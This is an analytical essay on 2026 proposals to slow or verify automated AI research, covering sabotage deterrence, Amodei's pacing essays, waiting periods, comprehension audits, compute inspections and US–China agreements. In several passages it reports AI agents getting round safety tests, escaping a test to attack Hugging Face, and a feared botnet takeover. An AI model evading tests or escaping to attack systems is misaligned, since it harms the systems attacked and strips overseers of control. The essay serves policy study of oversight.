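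Protecting data centres would reassure a state that held back, but it would also protect a state that was racing. Which effect matters more depends largely on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields much later than others, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. In that case, states would have time to adapt and little reason to attack. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a closed loop could suddenly carry one state far ahead, well-protected data centres would make that state much harder to stop.

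Shared dangers might make promises easier to keep. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race mathematically and finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. As in a Stag Hunt, that cooperation would depend on trust. Promises alone would not create trust, as Mazarr accepts, and the threat of sabotage could weaken it.

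### Which objections stand

Delaney multiplies the probabilities of three steps to estimate that MAIM has about a 25% chance of working: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that MAIM can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

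The complaint that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence is the weakest objection. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state can disable a project even if it could not retaliate after an attack, and that an unclear line can still discourage some behaviour. The precedents also support their claim that sabotage can delay a project.

The objection about detection is much stronger. Automated research can begin inside existing data centres, and the 2026 figures show companies moving towards it without any sudden, visible change. The doubts about whether sabotage would do lasting damage also stand, because a state can copy its models and reassign its chips. A delay of a year or two could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate inspections or make AI safer, but an attack would make both harder.

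Sabotage alone is therefore a poor way to enforce a ban on fully automated research. The threat would be more credible as a response to something both sides could see, such as a state building a hidden data centre or expelling inspectors from a site it had agreed to open. A state would still need a way to show that it was keeping to the ban, and a reason to believe that its rival would then not sabotage its data centres.

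## Proposals of 2026 to limit the speed of AI research, and how they would be checked

Several proposals of 2026 focused on speed because nobody can say exactly where AI-assisted research ends and a closed loop begins. Supporters use the term "pacing" for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

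### A request from inside the companies

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them had signed by September. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The signatories see a real risk that automated research will push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They add that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

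The statement calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that the option exists if people need it. It does not call for anyone to slow down. A government could agree without giving up any research, which helps explain how employees of competing companies could all sign.

Some signatories added comments. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

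### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In 2023 he had thought that slowing AI made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

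The essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company, access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

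*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down.

Amodei wanted American companies to slow down by no more than their lead over China. He warned that otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Those projects would risk losing control of their AI. If they kept control, Amodei thought, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

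This condition is hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope of gaining an extra year or two for safety work, which he thought could greatly reduce the danger. If American companies were eight months ahead, they could stop for eight months or work at half speed for sixteen before China caught up. Either way, they would gain only eight extra months. To gain two years, they would need a two-year lead, or China would have to slow down too.

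Amodei's answer was to protect the American lead by asking Washington to stop sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown, but these measures antagonise China, whose agreement the third step requires. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

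American critics also questioned how Amodei described China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This is a little unfair, since Amodei also expected Chinese projects to risk losing control. Shultz makes the stronger objection that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China care less about that risk. Senior Chinese scientists had signed the Beijing red lines two years earlier.

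### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broader power to pace the frontier. The government could block a company from releasing a model, and also from training it or using it internally, which would close the gap that the Venice plan left before deployment.

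Amodei's proposed speed limit is based on the idea that self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and make calculations on their chips more efficient. The other extreme is a closed loop, which he calls "full RSI" and considers too dangerous for any company to attempt. To separate the two, he proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified government agency could extend the period.

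Unlike the Beijing clause, this rule applies whether or not a person approved the research. An inspector would need to know when the company finished the model and what it had used the model for since.

Burtsev's formula for the growth of a small advantage, ln(R_AI)/τ, shows how a waiting period could act as a speed limit. The time τ that an improvement takes to help with the next round cannot be shorter than the wait. If R_AI is 1.5 and AI has eliminated every other delay, the advantage would take at least 154 days to double with a 90-day wait, and at least 24 days with a 14-day wait. A wait therefore matters little while companies take months to build each model, but it matters more as automation shortens the cycle.

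The calculation assumes that the rule covers every improvement. A company could make twenty small updates, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also use the new model for safety research, which the rule permits, and then apply the results to make its next model more capable. Either loophole would make the actual cycle shorter than the rule allows.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is far shorter than Amodei recommended and attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short delay stops a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. The company also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. During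 that time, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these measures into its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group suspects that this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods. If Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, that would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would postpone it by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait applied to every small improvement. Lifland stresses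 that all these figures are very uncertain.

These estimates are good evidence that a company can delay its largest training run without slowing its research much. They do not account for what Anthropic did during the delay. Fixing thousands of security flaws could make theft of its models less likely, even if the next model is delayed by only a few days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after Part 2 he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days.

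Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how long a slowdown has to last. Part 2 implies that careful companies could make the risks very small with little help from abroad. Lifland thinks this would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

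In Part 2, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but six days later he seemed more open to one. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he still opposed an American pause without China and called the chances of China joining "very low", but said "we should try". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports that he required any pause to be "truly global" and "verifiable".

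### Bans and a draft treaty

Some American legislators wanted to forbid the most dangerous research outright. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the listed traits would make today's AI illegal. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, was a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban would restrict less American research, but legislators would have to define self-improvement, and the Beijing scientists never managed to define it precisely.

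An American law cannot bind Chinese developers. MIRI tried to solve this problem with a draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and forbids research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. Lifland names the draft as one possible basis for a deal.

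The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require owners to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not break the training limit quickly. The limit is far below the largest training runs, so states would have to give up most frontier development. MIRI accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

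| Proposal | What it would limit | Whom it would bind | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet; it asks for the tools | Nobody | Seeks an international effort without naming China |
| Amodei's September essay | The rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, then other states | Slow down by no more than the American lead |
| Amodei's Part 2 | Use of new models in AI research for 60 to 90 days | AI companies under US law | Seek cooperation but keep export controls |
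| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced development | AI developers under US law | Cannot bind Chinese developers |
| Casar's narrower ban | Recursive self-improvement | AI developers under US law | Cannot bind Chinese developers |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and dangerous research | Every state that joins | China would lead the coalition with the United States |

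### Who should decide

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to the calls for pacing by saying that companies were free to slow down on their own. Anthropic's delay supports this, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals without making the world much safer, as in Conitzer's game. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so companies are less free to slow down together, which is why Amodei's second step depends on governments.

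The administration had little interest in helping. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving and saw AI leadership as a contest with China.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it told investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. A leader with those interests might favour rules that preserve its lead.

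Part 2 partly answers Karpf. Under Amodei's outline, a public agency would control the waiting period, and outside organisations would test the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also welcomes Amodei's position that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. But until Congress acts, Anthropic decides how long to wait.

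Others doubted Anthropic's sincerity. When the company suggested an international mechanism for slowing AI earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted companies to limit self-improvement immediately, condemned Anthropic on 18 November. The delay announced twelve days later shows that Anthropic would give something up, though not much by the AI Futures Project's estimate.

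### What embedded evaluators could check

Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was keeping to its 14-day wait, because the company can use a model internally long before the public knows it exists. An evaluator inside the company could note when training ended, check that research agents had no access to the new model, and read a sample of the agents' logs to see which model had done the work. Conversations with staff might reveal subtler breaches, such as a researcher asking the new model for ideas and passing them to the old one.

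Amodei wants evaluators to report incidents and to examine how a company trains its models, as well as the finished models. He cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Those supervisors have a regulator's legal powers behind them, whereas Anthropic's evaluators work at the company's invitation. Shultz supports the idea but expects evaluators to meet institutional obstacles that the public may not hear about for some time. METR has already had to withhold most of its best evidence about Anthropic's speed at the company's request.

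Embedded evaluators could give the American public and government good evidence that a company was obeying a limit. They would do much less to reassure China, which has little reason to trust an American non-profit. The United States would be very unlikely to give a Chinese inspector free access to Anthropic's offices.

### Comprehension audits

A company could comply with every waiting period while its staff lost track of what their agents were doing. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026 by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, proposes testing whether people still understand the work.

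Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and study its code, records and results. They would then question the people responsible for perhaps ninety minutes, as in a doctoral thesis defense. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. They would get little notice, to keep them from studying for the audit, which tests what they understood when they approved the work.

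At least one member of the team would need to give an adequate answer about each important aspect, but no single person would have to know everything. The team would need to understand thoroughly the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main choices, but would need only a good general grasp of the results. Nobody would have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since the whole field has only a limited understanding of that.

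A team could pass, pass on condition that it fills minor gaps, or fail. One critical gap in knowledge would mean failure. The company would then have to stop developing that piece of work and pause every release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected systems. Teams could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. A team that did not attend its audit in time would face the same restrictions until the audit took place.

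Auditors would need to examine only a random sample of the work. If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single important change that is badly understood.

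The audits could be used to check compliance with the strict reading of the Beijing clause, under which people must understand what they approve. But a team could pass the audit and still miss a dangerous tendency in the model, because the audit does not require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. An audit would also give the auditors detailed knowledge of the company's best methods, so no government would let a rival conduct one.

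### What monitoring compute can reveal

A rival state needs evidence it can gather without learning how the research works. Compute is the most promising source, because AI chips are scarce physical objects that use a lot of electricity. A data centre's power use gives a rough estimate of how many chips are running. Closer monitoring can often distinguish a large training run, in which thousands of chips work in sync for weeks, from a service whose load follows customer demand through the day.

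AI research agents are much harder to identify. An agent that designs a better training method and an agent that fixes a shop's website use chips in almost the same way, since both are trained models producing text and code. A power meter also can't distinguish an experiment planned by a person from one planned by an AI. Compute monitoring can therefore show how much research a state could be doing, but not who is directing it or how good the ideas are.

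Lifland prefers capping the compute used for AI research to holding back a model until its developer has shown that it is safe. An advantage of a cap is that inspectors count chips and do not have to judge a model's abilities. A hypothetical treaty can illustrate the separate question of whether a rival could confirm that the cap was being followed.

### How a rival could confirm a cap

Suppose state A has two million AI chips, and a treaty allows it to use 100,000 of them for AI research agents and the experiments they run. Both A and state B want B to be able to confirm that A is keeping to this limit without learning A's methods.

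B would need inspectors on site, because watching from outside would not be accurate enough. If B's estimate of A's total were wrong by only 5%, the error would be as large as the entire cap.

A could begin by naming the data halls where its research agents run. B's inspectors would count the chips in those halls, seal the equipment, and check the cables to make sure A could not secretly connect chips from elsewhere. This part of the agreement would be fairly easy to check, and the inspectors would not have to look at a screen or read any code.

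The harder task is to show that no research agents are running on the other 1.9 million chips. A could keep a record of the work on each chip and immediately send B a cryptographic hash of it. This short code does not reveal the record, but it would no longer match if A changed the record later.

B would then choose some records at random, and A would load them into a checking computer in a sealed room, using equipment that both states had examined. The computer would confirm that each record matched its fingerprint, rerun the work to check that A had not invented it, and determine whether it was AI research. It would report only "pass" or "fail", and technicians would then destroy its memory while both sides watched, so B would learn nothing else about the work.

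The number of checks B needs depends on the size of the violation. If A were secretly using another 50,000 chips for research, about 2.6% of the work on the 1.9 million chips would be illegal. B would need 173 random checks for a 99% chance of finding some of it, or 348 if A disguised the work well enough that the computer missed half the illegal samples. Monthly checks on this scale seem practical, and they could catch A within the two months that mattered in the earlier example of a six-month lead.

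False alarms could cause more trouble. If the computer wrongly failed 1% of innocent samples, each round of 348 checks would produce three or four false alarms. B could not treat each one as a breach, so the treaty would need a second stage, perhaps with a few experts from a neutral country who examined the failed samples and kept them secret.

The weakest part of the procedure is judging what counts as AI research. A customer might use an agent to train a small model for reading X-rays, which involves many of the same techniques as the forbidden research. A broader definition of research in the treaty would restrict more of this harmless work. A government could also set up a company that looked like an ordinary customer and have it do the forbidden research.

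These checks would miss any chips that A never declared. If A had hidden 2% of its stock, it would have 40,000 chips for secret research. The two states would have to trace chips from the factories that make them, as MIRI's draft proposes, and rely on spies and whistleblowers to find the rest. A might also refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres. If it kept more than 100,000 chips there, B could not confirm that A was keeping to the cap.

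An agreement would weaken over time even if both sides kept it. If computing costs keep falling by three quarters a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 100,000 chips' worth of research agents could do four times as much work after one year and sixteen times as much after two. To hold the amount of work steady, the states would have to cut the cap by three quarters every year, and the agreement could break down at each cut.

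The procedure would keep A's models and methods secret, but not the size and location of its data centres. Under MAIM, a rival would target those data centres for sabotage. A state that feared an attack might therefore refuse the inspections even if it intended to keep to the cap.

A rival could confirm a waiting period more easily if the states made it stricter than Amodei's, for example by banning all use of a new model for its first 60 days except safety tests in a hall that inspectors could watch. A would register a fingerprint of each model when training ended, and the checking computer would confirm that every sample came from a registered model at least 60 days old. The check would no longer depend on what counts as research. However, companies would lose two months of sales from every new model, and the public would wait two months longer for any benefits.

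## What governments agreed on in 2026 and what they left out

Governments took four steps on advanced AI between September and November 2026. Leaders of some twenty countries called for AI to stay under human control. The United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Six American companies signed an accord with the White House, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the role of people in military decisions. None of these steps included a limit on automated AI research. Rival states may be accepting only limits that require them to give up little, or officials may not yet know how to define and check a limit on this research.

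### The call from heads of government

On 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's busiest week, 22 leaders and ministers published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland posted. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland head the list, which also includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They noted that AI systems had recently got round safety tests and broken into real computer systems, and they made three requests:

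1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of ability.

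The first request leaves the same gap as the scientists' Venice plan, because a company would not have to test a model that it used only for its own research.

The third request comes closest to a limit on automated research, since an institution that could verify claims and watch for thresholds is much of what such a limit would need. But the leaders named no threshold, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. They also did not mention self-improvement. The closest they came was the principle that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", which a company could claim to satisfy by having a manager approve whatever its research agents propose.

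The signatories gave up very little by joining the call, since none of their countries is home to a leading AI company. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. Not all of these countries opposed the idea. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

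The text stayed open for other leaders to endorse, which probably explains why later counts are higher. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day, and the civil society groups behind the September statement on recursive self-improvement cited more than 27 heads of state and government.

Like those groups, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to go further. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he welcomed the leaders' concern but asked every country to halt the most dangerous work, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also wanted countries to license AI companies before they develop a system as well as before they release it, which would have closed the gap in the first request.

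### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI partly through their trade talks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a partner at an advisory firm, expected the negotiators to begin by defining basic terms such as "frontier model". According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

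The White House announced the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its wording alongside China's, and the two texts are almost identical. In both, the governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The texts differ slightly on when the next exchange would take place, which is "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

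The American and Chinese accounts use different names for the technology. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's record, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter in later negotiations because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, whereas researchers reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. A treaty to limit superintelligence might therefore cover every chatbot under the official American usage but no existing system under the researchers' definition.

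Other parts of the same deal were more specific than the AI item, which contains no quantities. The two governments set tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods, and China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Xinhua lists the AI item seventh of eight.

The channel could still be useful. If AI agents escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a quick call might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack by the US government. The channel could also reduce one danger of deterrence by sabotage, because a government whose training runs kept failing could use it to ask whether a rival was responsible, although it might not believe the answer.

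A closed research loop that worked as intended would not be an incident, so nobody would have to report it. Each government also decides for itself what to disclose. A state could therefore keep every promise it made in September while automating its AI research in secret.

### An accord with the companies

Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor. An independent board committee should receive all the reports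 and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord goes further than the heads of government did by starting its monitoring during training, so it could cover a model that a company uses only internally. But none of its four layers limits how much research a company may hand to its models or how fast that research may go. A company whose agents ran the whole research process would still comply with the accord if its controls worked as designed.

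Nothing in the accord is enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could add a rule on self-improvement later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

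In November Amodei wrote that the accord encouraged industry-wide steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. This gives the accord too much credit, because an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work may see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The auditor's reports also go to the board, so the Chinese government would learn nothing from them.

### People in military decisions

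Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview.

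Bessent's descriptions of the agreement do not quite match. At one point he said it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at others only "major" actions or operations. The first version would apply to a drone choosing between two trucks. The others might allow a general to order an attack and leave the choice of targets to machines. "Involved" is also a weak word, like "approval" in the scientists' Beijing red line, because a person can be involved in a decision without understanding it or having time to change it.

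*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement covers more than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it requires little of either government, since political leaders and generals rarely want to give up command.

| Position | Who took it | What it contains | Whether a rival state could check it |
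|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-of-government call, September | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Requests for tests before deployment, shared incident reports and perhaps a new institution | Only if UN members create the institution |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | United States and China | Talks about risks and benefits, and a way to report incidents | No, each government decides what to report |
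| White House accord, September | Trump and six American companies | Internal controls, audits and oversight by the board | No, the reports go to each company's board |
| Shenzhen agreement, November | Trump and Xi, as Bessent described it | People stay involved in military decisions | No, neither government has explained how it would work |

### What Washington wants

Trump's remarks on AI changed that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The following week he told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported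 that on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump's main concern is America's position relative to China. A limit on American companies alone would weaken that position, but one that both countries kept might not. He could then accept "joint guardrails" in principle, although he has not said whether they could include limits on research.

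In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between competing with China and the promise about military decisions. He would find it much harder to reconcile that competition with a limit on automated AI research, which would slow the work that is supposed to preserve the lead.

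The administration has shown that it will restrict a model when it sees a specific threat. According to the Washington Examiner, it pressed Anthropic to disable access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. The administration's resistance to limits on research therefore does not come from a blanket refusal to interfere with AI companies.

### Does Beijing believe in the prize?

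Chinese officials have said more about human control than about winning. During the September visit, Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That phrase describes things people do with AI, so it does not obviously cover a research programme that people lose control of despite good intentions.

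On one reading, China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to strengthen the economy and the state, and do not expect a single breakthrough to settle the contest. The State Council's 2025 plan fits this reading, since it set targets for adopting AI but none for building artificial general intelligence. If the reading is right, Beijing would give up little by accepting a limit on automated research, but would also have little reason to ask for one.

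There are also signs that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the centre of Chinese politics. In November 2026 Qiushi, the theoretical journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published an article about it. An article in Qiushi can introduce a concept to officials across the country, but it is not a government decision. The prospect of an intelligence explosion can also be a reason for either caution or haste, and Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in 2025, had already made both arguments that summer.

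Leaders of Chinese AI companies have openly shown interest in recursive self-improvement. This is better evidence about the companies than about the state, since a company may pursue automated research simply because its engineers are expensive and its American competitors are already doing it. But if the Chinese government came to believe that automated research could give a decisive advantage, it would find companies that wanted to do the work.

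A third reading treats suspicion of the United States as the main factor. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on China's AI development further. Someone who holds this view could reject a limit because they believe the Americans would use it to protect their lead, even if they don't believe in a decisive prize. The new chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit gave that belief about the Americans some support.

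The third reading fits the available evidence best, because it explains why Beijing accepts talks and speaks of human control while treating American proposals to slow down as hostile. The evidence doesn't rule out the other two. Officials may disagree among themselves, and a government that secretly wanted the prize would probably also describe its plans as economic. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, Beijing might be talking about adoption because it can't yet win a race, and might change its mind if its chips improve.

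### Two explanations for the missing limit

The simplest explanation for the omission is that the states most able to automate AI research want the advantages it might bring. They accepted a hotline, further talks and a promise about military command, which required little of them. They did not accept, and perhaps never discussed, a limit on the work that could give one of them a lasting lead. The countries that asked for the most in September were the least likely to gain that lead.

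The other explanation is that a limit on automated AI research is not ready to be adopted. The United States and China could not agree on a name for the technology in September, so they were far from agreeing on when AI assistance becomes a closed loop. OpenAI and Anthropic published many of their figures on automated research only in 2026. Researchers still dispute what to measure, and a rival could not easily verify compliance without seeing a company's secrets.

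Governments also tend to respond to harm they have already seen. After a summer of escapes and attacks by AI agents, the heads of government mentioned AI systems breaking into real computers, the companies promised to prevent unintended hacking, and Trump and Xi set up a channel for incidents. Nobody can yet point to a disaster caused by recursive self-improvement, so it drew less attention from officials drafting short statements in a hurry.

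The heads-of-government call is the best evidence for this second explanation. Countries with no prospect of winning the strategic prize left self-improvement out of the text, even though they would lose little from a ban and it would restrain powers that might one day dominate them. If the prize were the only obstacle, they should have been happy to name self-improvement. But they may have kept the text mild in the hope that Washington and Beijing would sign later, in which case the great powers' interest in the prize influenced the document even though they did not join it.

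The Shenzhen agreement between Trump and Xi is evidence that governments can agree on terms that are vague and hard to verify. Its promise about military decisions is vague, and no outsider can see whether an officer made a choice or merely confirmed one.

The two subjects differ in how much a state could gain by cheating. If China let machines make some military decisions, the United States might be at a disadvantage in a battle, but it could respond by doing the same. If China secretly ran a closed research loop that worked as the strongest believers in decisive advantage expect, the United States might never catch up. A government can accept a promise it cannot check if breaking it would do limited harm. It needs better checks the greater it imagines the prize to be, so the two explanations overlap.

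The White House accord has no limit on automated research, although checking would be far easier at home, where the American government would not need Chinese permission to inspect companies. The omission is limited evidence of why governments left out such limits, because Trump refused every binding rule, including rules on dangers that have nothing to do with a race. He may also have thought that an American limit without a Chinese one would give the prize away.

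Both motives also shaped the nuclear test ban of 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline that June, and in August they and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which are harder to detect, because they could not agree on inspections. This also let them keep developing new weapons. Methods for detecting underground explosions later improved a great deal, but in 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all tests. Some senators still doubted that other countries would be caught cheating, and some wanted to keep the option of testing.

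The case suggests that a hotline can be a first step towards real limits, and that states start by limiting the activities they can observe. It also suggests that better verification does not stop governments from wanting to keep a military option, though it makes that wish harder to hide.
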